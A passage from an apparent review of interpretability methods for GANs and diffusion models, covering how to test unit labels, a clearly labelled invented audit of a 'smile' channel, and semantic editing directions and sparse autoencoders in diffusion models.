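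It is also hard to guess which states are normal. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, use the Gaussian distribution as a warning. In many dimensions, nearly all of its mass lies in a thin shell, like a soap bubble. For 512 numbers the shell has a radius of $\sqrt{512} = 22.6$, and the lengths of random codes have a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The average of two random codes has a length of about 16, which is roughly nine standard deviations too short, even though each number in it looks unremarkable. (Progressive GAN and StyleGAN rescale every code to a fixed length, which solves this problem in Z but not in later layers.)

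Changing many units at once degrades the generated images further. As Tousi and colleagues ablated more units in layer 6 of their Progressive GANs, the FID rose ever more steeply.

Dravid and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, also found that editing units directly caused artefacts in large GANs trained on varied pictures. They therefore specify the feature maps they want and search for 500 steps for a latent code that produces similar ones. They emptied a glass of beer and reduced the water in a fountain by targeting only one or two feature maps. Because the generator makes the new picture from a latent code, its layers are more likely to stay consistent with one another. But a new code also changes all the other units, so the edit no longer isolates the chosen ones. Because the two kinds of edit have opposite weaknesses, a label that both support is more credible.

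It also helps to try an intervention at several strengths and compare the values it sets with the unit's range over random codes. An effect that starts small and grows smoothly within that range is probably relevant to the generator's normal operation, while one that appears only outside that range probably isn't.

Leavitt and Morcos stress that even a clean ablation shows what happens when a unit is removed from a network that trained with it, but not whether the network needed to learn such a unit. In an earlier study of classifiers, they penalised units during training for responding selectively to particular classes. The classifiers mostly worked just as well, and some worked better.

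### Does it recur in another training run or model?

A component may be specific to one training run. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders with six methods for learning disentangled codes, on seven sets of mostly simple pictures, with 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The seed's share could differ for GANs, but a claim about StyleGAN in general, rather than one set of weights, should be checked on at least a second training run.

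Comparing two GANs is harder than comparing two classifiers, because there is no simple way to make both generate the same picture. *Rosetta Neurons* gets around this by comparing GANs with recognition networks:

1. Generate 1,600 pictures with the GAN and keep the feature maps of all its units.
2. Show the pictures to a recognition network and keep its feature maps as well.
3. Enlarge the maps to a common size and compute the correlation between every GAN unit and every recognition unit, over all pictures and positions.
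4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
5. Repeat this with other recognition networks, keep the GAN units that have a match in all of them, and merge units with similar maps into one concept.

The study covered three GANs (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL) and five recognition networks, some trained with class labels or text and others with neither. About 50 shared concepts typically emerged. For pictures of people holding a fish, these concepts included the fish, the person's head and hand, contours and skin tone. The method uses no segmentation network, so it can find concepts that aren't on any list, but a person has to name them.

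A unit with counterparts in several differently trained networks is unlikely to be a quirk of one run. But correlation doesn't show that the unit causes anything to appear in the image, and different networks can make the same mistake. For example, in one picture of a dog whose tongue wasn't visible, StyleGAN-XL and a recognition network both had units active where the tongue would normally be.

Matching also needs a baseline, since the most strongly correlated pair always passes step 4, even if its correlation is poor. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, for newer language and vision models but not for GANs. They counted units as shared only when each was the other's closest match. Untrained networks had few shared units, and the number didn't grow steadily with network size. In trained networks, the number grew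 in proportion to $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the total number of units and $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared units, so the shared fraction falls by about 60%. The shared units also became more selective as the networks grew, while the others remained less selective.

If GANs follow the same pattern, most units in a large generator have no counterpart in other models, so failing to find one is only weak evidence against a unit's label in that generator.

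### Did someone choose it by eye?

Pictures are persuasive, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that choosing among them invites cherry-picking, intentional or not. They also describe how several methods for explaining classifiers with heat maps produced almost the same maps after researchers randomised the network's weights. Those maps could hardly have shown what the network had learned.

A claim needs to be falsifiable, which means that some possible result would show it to be wrong. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), this requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions, and clear criteria for success and failure. Leavitt and Morcos illustrate the idea by strengthening a hypothesis about classifiers in stages. A version for a church generator might go like this:

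- "Tree units are fundamental to this generator." No experiment could refute this.
- "This generator has units that match trees." This could be false, but with 512 units and a low IoU threshold it rarely will be.
- "Ablating these 20 units reduces the number of tree pixels." This predicts the effect of an intervention.
- "On new pictures, ablating these 20 units removes at least 40% of tree pixels, more than any of 100 random groups of 20, and changes building pixels by less than 5%." This also specifies what would count as failure.

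Leavitt and Morcos praise GAN Dissection for making predictions of the third kind instead of stopping at correlations.

Testing on new pictures matters because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by chance. To guard against this in a study of a scene classifier, Bau and colleagues ranked its units on training pictures and tested the effect of removing them on held-out ones. Removing the top 20 of 512 units lowered the accuracy for ski resorts from 81.4% to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing the other 492 lowered it only to 77.7%. Making new pictures with a generator takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to reuse the ones that suggested the label.

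Testing more candidates also produces more accidental matches. If someone tests all 9,088 style channels of a StyleGAN2 for a link with smiling, and each has a 5% chance of passing by accident, about 454 will pass even if none has anything to do with smiles. To limit such false discoveries among 512 features from a language model, Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, paired each feature with a "knockoff", an artificial feature with the same correlations but no link to the outcome. Enkhbayar kept the 129 features that beat their knockoffs by a margin chosen to limit false discoveries to an expected 10%. The other 383 may include real features with too little evidence to pass.

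For a generator, a simpler baseline is a set of random components from the same layer, chosen to change the picture about as much as the claimed component does. If that component was the best of 500 candidates, the fair comparison is with the best of 500 random ones, not with their average.

### An invented audit of a "smile" channel

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher tries out style channels in a StyleGAN2 for faces, sees that changing one channel makes six faces smile, and labels that channel "smile". A colleague writes down what should happen if the label is right, then tests these predictions on 1,000 neutral faces generated from new latent codes. The people who rate the pictures don't know which channel has changed.

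| Check | Prediction | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | At least 80% of faces smile more | 74% |
| Random baseline | At most 10% do so for the best of 50 random channels | 9% |
| Uniqueness | Random mixtures of the layer's channels do worse, and no other channel exceeds 20% | Best mixture 12%, but another channel reaches 41% |
| One concept | The effect is similar for adults and children | Adults 80%, children 35% |
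| Correlated concepts | People who already smile with closed lips keep them closed | 91% open their mouths and show their teeth |
| Normal states | The edit works within the channel's usual range | It does; at twice the strength the teeth look distorted |
| Another training run | One channel has the same effect | Three channels share it |

The channel clearly has an effect, because 74% is far above the baseline, but the original claim failed by the standard set in advance. The closed-lip smiles suggest that the channel exposes the teeth. People who show their teeth in photographs are usually smiling, so the generator usually adds the rest of the smile when it starts from a neutral face.

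"Shows the teeth" is a better label, but it was based on these pictures, so testing it requires new ones. The colleague generates another 1,000 faces, this time with surprised expressions, and predicts that at least 80% of the adults will show more teeth and at most 10% will look happier. The results are 92% and 7%. They support the claim that, in this one generator and within its usual range, the channel exposes the teeth of adults. Its effect on children remains unexplained, and at least one other channel may contribute to the same effect in adults.

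## Using the same methods on diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. At each step the same network receives the current noisy picture and predicts the noise in it. This network is usually a U-Net, which shrinks its feature maps to a coarse grid in the middle and then enlarges them again. In the version that adds no fresh randomness, one step is

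$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\, P_t + D_t$$

where $P_t$ is the current estimate of the finished picture, $D_t$ puts most of the predicted noise back, and $\alpha_t$ rises towards 1 as the picture gets cleaner.

Most GAN methods rely on a short latent code and a single pass through the network, but a diffusion model has neither. Its starting noise contains as many numbers as the picture being denoised, and editing the noisy pictures directly degrades the result. Each unit also has a different feature map at every step, so an ablation has to specify steps as well as cells. Inversion is easier, however, because running the steps above in reverse recovers the starting noise of a real photograph almost exactly.

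### Do diffusion models have semantic directions?

Li and colleagues, who developed LatentGandr to explore latent spaces, write that diffusion models "lack clearly defined semantic axes". They say this is because a GAN computes a picture directly from a structured code, while a diffusion model refines random noise. They state this as background, and none of the four experiments they list tests it. *ColorwAI* (2024), a paper on recolouring textile designs, had described the question as still under discussion.

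Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, had already reported such directions in the U-Net's deepest feature maps, which they call h-space. To find a smile direction, they train a small network that outputs a shift $\Delta h_t$ for each step. It minimises

$$\lambda_1 \left(1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\lVert \Delta I \rVert \lVert \Delta T \rVert}\right) + \lambda_2 \left| P_t^{\text{edit}} - P_t^{\text{source}} \right|$$

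where $\Delta T$ is the difference between CLIP's codes for "smiling face" and "face", and $\Delta I$ is the difference between its codes for the edited and original pictures. The second term discourages unnecessary changes. Training takes 1,000 pictures and about 20 minutes on three GPUs. The shifts apply only during the early steps, when the model settles the overall content.

Kwon and colleagues argue that the shift must affect $P_t$ but not $D_t$, because otherwise the two effects cancel. If the predicted noise changes by $\Delta\epsilon$ in both terms, the next picture changes by

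$$\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}} - \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

where $\beta_t$ is the small amount of noise that belongs to step $t$. With $\alpha_t = 0.5$ and $\beta_t = 0.001$, the factor is only −0.0007. Changing $P_t$ alone gives −0.71, about a thousand times as much.

But this calculation covers a single step, and small changes can add up over many steps. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) left out the asymmetry, which requires two passes through the U-Net per step, and got very similar edits just by scaling the direction. So the asymmetry amplifies an edit but doesn't seem essential.

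The h-space shifts behaved much like GAN directions. A shift optimised on one picture had the same effect on others, doubling it strengthened the effect, and reversing it worked even though training hadn't included negative shifts. Averaging the shifts over 20 pictures, or over all the edited steps, gave nearly the same results. Kwon and colleagues support these properties mostly with example pictures. Their user study, with 80 participants, compared the edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each property. Participants preferred the h-space edits in 95% of comparisons for ordinary face attributes and 77% for churches. The study shows that the edits look good, but it doesn't measure how many other attributes they change. Kwon and colleagues note that the edits rarely affect the overall style or surrounding objects.

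### Directions from attention weights

Kwon and colleagues' method needs text naming the property in advance. In *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025) look for directions without text, pictures or training. They adapt SeFa, which finds the directions that a GAN's first weights stretch most. A self-attention layer lets each cell of the feature maps draw on all the others. It multiplies the features $Z$ by three weight matrices to get queries $ZW_Q$, keys $ZW_K$ and values $ZW_V$. The queries and keys determine how much each cell draws on every other cell, and the values determine what it receives.

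Anand and colleagues ask which small shift $n$ of the features changes the layer's output most. After several approximations, the answer is the leading eigenvector of

$$C = W_Q^T W_Q + W_K^T W_K + W_V^T W_V$$

and the later eigenvectors give further directions. They add the chosen direction during steps between 80% and 50% of the original noise schedule.

The approximations are strong. One treats the features as uncorrelated, which is plausible while the picture is mostly noise. Another treats the attention pattern $S$ as if $S^T S$ were the identity matrix, which would mean that each cell attends to only one cell, either itself or another, and that no two cells attend to the same one. That is hard to reconcile with a layer meant to mix information. The order of the matrices is also worth checking when reimplementing the method. With queries defined as $ZW_Q$, the squared length of $nW_Q$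 is $nW_QW_Q^Tn^T$, so the formula should use $WW^T$ unless the software stores the weights transposed.

The edits scored well, whatever the merits of the derivation. Anand and colleagues tested 15 directions on 100 faces each and scored the results on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their method scored 0.82 for similarity to the original person and 0.75 for agreement with the intended text, while Kwon and colleagues' method scored 0.75 and 0.62. Weaker edits would preserve identity better but should also match the text less well, so weak editing can't easily explain both results. Finding and applying a direction took 3 seconds, compared with 79 for the fastest alternative. But Anand and colleagues don't report how many eigenvectors had no clear effect, and a person still has to name the useful ones.

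### Why both sides can be partly right

Directions in h-space can be hard to read. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) tried to assign an h-space vector to each text prompt, but the vectors from an ordinary diffusion run were noisy and depended heavily on the step. They therefore added a small set of weights that lets the model predict the finished picture in one pass, and took the vector from that pass.

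These vectors were clear enough to compare concepts. For a neutral prompt such as "a doctor", Zeng and colleagues computed

$$\Delta = d(h_f, h_0) - d(h_m, h_0)$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance and $h_0$, $h_f$ and $h_m$ are the vectors for the neutral, female and male prompts. A positive value means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male one, as it was for chefs, construction workers and police officers. Replacing "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man" gave similar values (a correlation of 0.92), although honorifics such as "Ms." and "Mr." agreed less well (0.72). As a check, Zeng and colleagues classified pictures from the neutral prompts, and the professions closest to the male prompt also produced the fewest pictures of women.

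Some information is stable even in ordinary runs. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) found that pictures in different artists' styles formed separate clusters in h-space at four noise levels, although such clusters are weaker evidence than an edit.

Sun and colleagues take the middle position that h-space contains rich semantic information but no ready-made list of controls. This fits the evidence better than Li and colleagues' claim. Li and colleagues may still be right that GAN directions are easier to interpret, because the papers by Li, Kwon, Anand, Zeng and their colleagues don't compare GAN and diffusion directions on the same attributes with a measure of side effects.

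### Sparse autoencoders

Edits in h-space mostly change attributes of the main object. Sparse autoencoders, which first became popular for interpreting language models, can also change details at chosen places and the style of the picture. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's values $h$ as a sum of learned feature vectors:

$$h \approx \sum_{i} s_i \mathbf{f}_i, \qquad s = \sigma\big(W(h - b) + b'\big)$$

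The autoencoder usually has more features than the layer has units, but most of the coefficients $s_i$ are zero for any given input. Suppose a layer has two units with values 3 and 4. If one of the feature vectors is (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can describe both values with a single coefficient of 5. The extra features may allow the method to separate concepts that superposition has mixed in one unit.

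Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can make a picture in one to four steps. In the one-step setting it has a single pass, like a GAN. (Chen and colleagues also chose a one-step diffusion model when they divided features into components for sets of patches.)

The procedure resembles GAN Dissection with learned features in place of units:

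1. Generate pictures from 1.5 million prompts and record how four of the network's transformer blocks change the features at each cell of a 16×16 grid. This gives 384 million vectors per block.
2. Train one autoencoder per block to reconstruct these vectors. The best version has 5,120 features, four times as many as the numbers in each vector, and lets at most 160 be active at a cell.
3. Compute each feature's coefficient at every cell, which gives it a feature map.
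4. Test the feature by adding $A_{ij}\mathbf{f}_i$ at chosen cells, where $A_{ij}$ sets the strength, and see how the picture changes.

Unlike GAN Dissection, this doesn't require a segmentation network to find the features, although a person or another model still has to name them.

To test whether features could be used to edit pictures, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They used a segmentation network to find the two animals, then took the features that differed most between the pictures and transferred them from one to the other. The test covered nine kinds of edit and 296 pairs. For the same amount of change to the picture, sparse features matched the new prompt better than the blocks' ordinary units in every category except deleting objects, where the object often moved elsewhere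 instead of disappearing.

The autoencoder's advantage over cruder methods is less clear. Copying the whole difference in activations between the two animals, without an autoencoder, was also highly effective, and moving more of the sparse features brought their results closer to those of the full copy. The autoencoder does make it possible to move only some of the features and see what each contributes.

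The blocks also had different roles. One block mattered most for objects and local details, and another for colour, material and style. The bottleneck block contributed little, which is surprising given how well edits in h-space work. Kwon and colleagues had warned that h-space might behave differently in latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the picture.

Although Surkov and colleagues trained only on single-step generation, the same features reconstructed the activations well in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the original SDXL with 20 steps. The active features settled early and changed little from one step to the next. Many diffusion models make two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference. Adding a feature to both makes the effects interfere, so Surkov and colleagues add it to the prediction with the prompt and subtract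 it from the one without.

Sparse features can also represent things that no segmentation network would label. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a feature that responds to pictures arranged along a diagonal from top left to bottom right, whatever objects they contain. To visualise it, the researchers searched for images that activate it strongly and found some with activations of 7 to 10.6, while ordinary pictures reached at most 3 to 4. The visualisations are therefore outside the model's usual range, and the ordinary pictures with the same diagonal are better evidence for the label.

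Two other studies tie the features to named concepts. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, choose the concepts before training, much as a concept bottleneck does. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, their method reconstructed pictures whose combinations of concepts were absent from training. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) names the features after training on the compressed codes of audio autoencoders. It fits linear maps from the sparse features to pitch, loudness and a simple measure of timbre, which tests only whether the features predict these properties.

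### A gap in work on GANs

Nobody seems to have published a sparse autoencoder trained on the layers of a GAN generator. The closest work is probably *StyleAutoEncoder for manipulating image attributes using pre-trained StyleGAN* (2024), which trains an autoencoder on StyleGAN's latent code to separate attributes but doesn't learn a sparse code for the feature maps.

There is no obvious technical obstacle. A GAN layer with a 32×32 grid has 1,024 cells, so 375,000 generated pictures would provide as many vectors as Surkov and colleagues used for each block. PandA already learns feature vectors in a similar way, but keeps them nearly at right angles to each other, so they can't outnumber the units. A good first test would be to try this on the units that draw people in one cluster of pictures and trees in another. If superposition causes the double meaning, a sparse autoencoder should find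 separate features for people and trees.

### Carrying style channels over to diffusion features

GeoNaviDiff, by Sun and colleagues, uses StyleGAN2 as a source of controls and a diffusion model to draw the result. After selecting a set of meaningful style channels, they train a network, the Navigator, to translate a change in one of them into a change in h-space:

1. Invert a photograph with e4e, then generate two StyleGAN pictures: a plain reconstruction and one with the style channel changed.
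2. Add the same noise to the photograph and both generated pictures, and record their h-space features.
3. Scale each set of features to length 1, so that all three are points on a sphere. The arc from the reconstruction to the edited picture represents the edit.
4. Move this arc along the sphere so that it starts at the photograph, and call its starting direction and length $\xi^*$.
5. Train the Navigator to predict $\xi^*$ from the style change, the step and the photograph's features, with the loss $\mathbb{E}\lVert u - \xi^* \rVert^2$, where $u$ is its prediction.

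The reconstruction is necessary because StyleGAN never reproduces the photograph exactly. A change measured from the photograph to the edited picture would include these inversion errors as well as the edit, so the target would be nonzero even without an edit.

When editing, GeoNaviDiff follows the arc instead of adding a vector. If the features are at (1, 0) and the predicted change is (0, 0.5), adding it gives (1, 0.5), which has length 1.12. Following the arc gives (cos 0.5, sin 0.5) = (0.88, 0.48), which still has length 1. The length matters because the U-Net also passes features around the bottleneck, their size normally varies with that of the bottleneck features, and a mismatch causes visible artefacts. To keep errors from accumulating, the Navigator takes the features of an unedited copy of the photograph as input at every step.

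In the next table, leakage measures changes outside the target region, and disentanglement is the score described for latent spaces.

| Method | FID, faces | FID, animal faces | FID, cars | Leakage, faces | Disentanglement, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e4e with StyleGAN | 75.74 | 26.65 | 84.08 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Kwon and colleagues | 53.91 | 20.90 | 28.52 | 0.18 | – |
| GeoNaviDiff | 26.78 | 13.66 | 18.92 | 0.08 | 0.76 |

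GeoNaviDiff also beat the eight other methods in the comparison on every measure. Its lower FID suggests that the diffusion model avoids much of the damage from GAN inversion. The disentanglement score is weaker evidence about h-space, because the controls come from S, which scored 0.75 in Wu and colleagues' own test on faces. The two tests may use different attributes, however. A more useful comparison would apply the same style channels in StyleGAN and through GeoNaviDiff, to show how much selectivity the translation preserves.

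The method also inherits StyleGAN's limits. If a style channel changes two things at once, the Navigator learns to change both, and it can't learn an edit that StyleGAN can't generate. The method requires a StyleGAN trained on similar pictures. The predicted change depends on the photograph and the step, so the method produces a rule for finding directions, whereas Kwon and colleagues' simplest version uses one fixed direction for all photographs and steps.

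### Why one study replaced GANSpace

Cherep and colleagues needed pictures they could vary one property at a time, to study which faces vision-language models associate with words like "trustworthy". Similar earlier experiments with human participants had used StyleGAN and GANSpace. Cherep and colleagues instead used SliderSpace, a 2025 method for diffusion models, because many GANSpace directions are entangled and only sometimes recognisable, and because FLUX, their diffusion model, makes more realistic and varied pictures than StyleGAN.

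SliderSpace also uses PCA, but on the finished pictures. It generates pictures from many prompts, converts them to CLIP codes and finds the principal directions of those codes. For each direction, it trains a small set of extra weights whose strength works as a slider. It trains each slider to move a picture's CLIP code along that slider's direction, consistently across prompts and starting noise.

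This still requires human judgement, since Cherep and colleagues chose the usable sliders by hand. One slider they kept is labelled "Masculine/Receding Hairline". Directions at right angles in CLIP's space can still combine two concepts, as principal components in W can. Li and colleagues make a related criticism, that users may struggle to predict what a slider will do.

Cherep and colleagues' choice of SliderSpace suggests that GAN directions have become less competitive as a practical tool for making controlled, realistic pictures. It isn't evidence that SliderSpace's controls are less entangled, because they didn't test it side by side with GANSpace. GAN directions still reveal more about the generator itself, because GANSpace finds directions that already exist in a trained network, while SliderSpace adds new weights to produce its effects.
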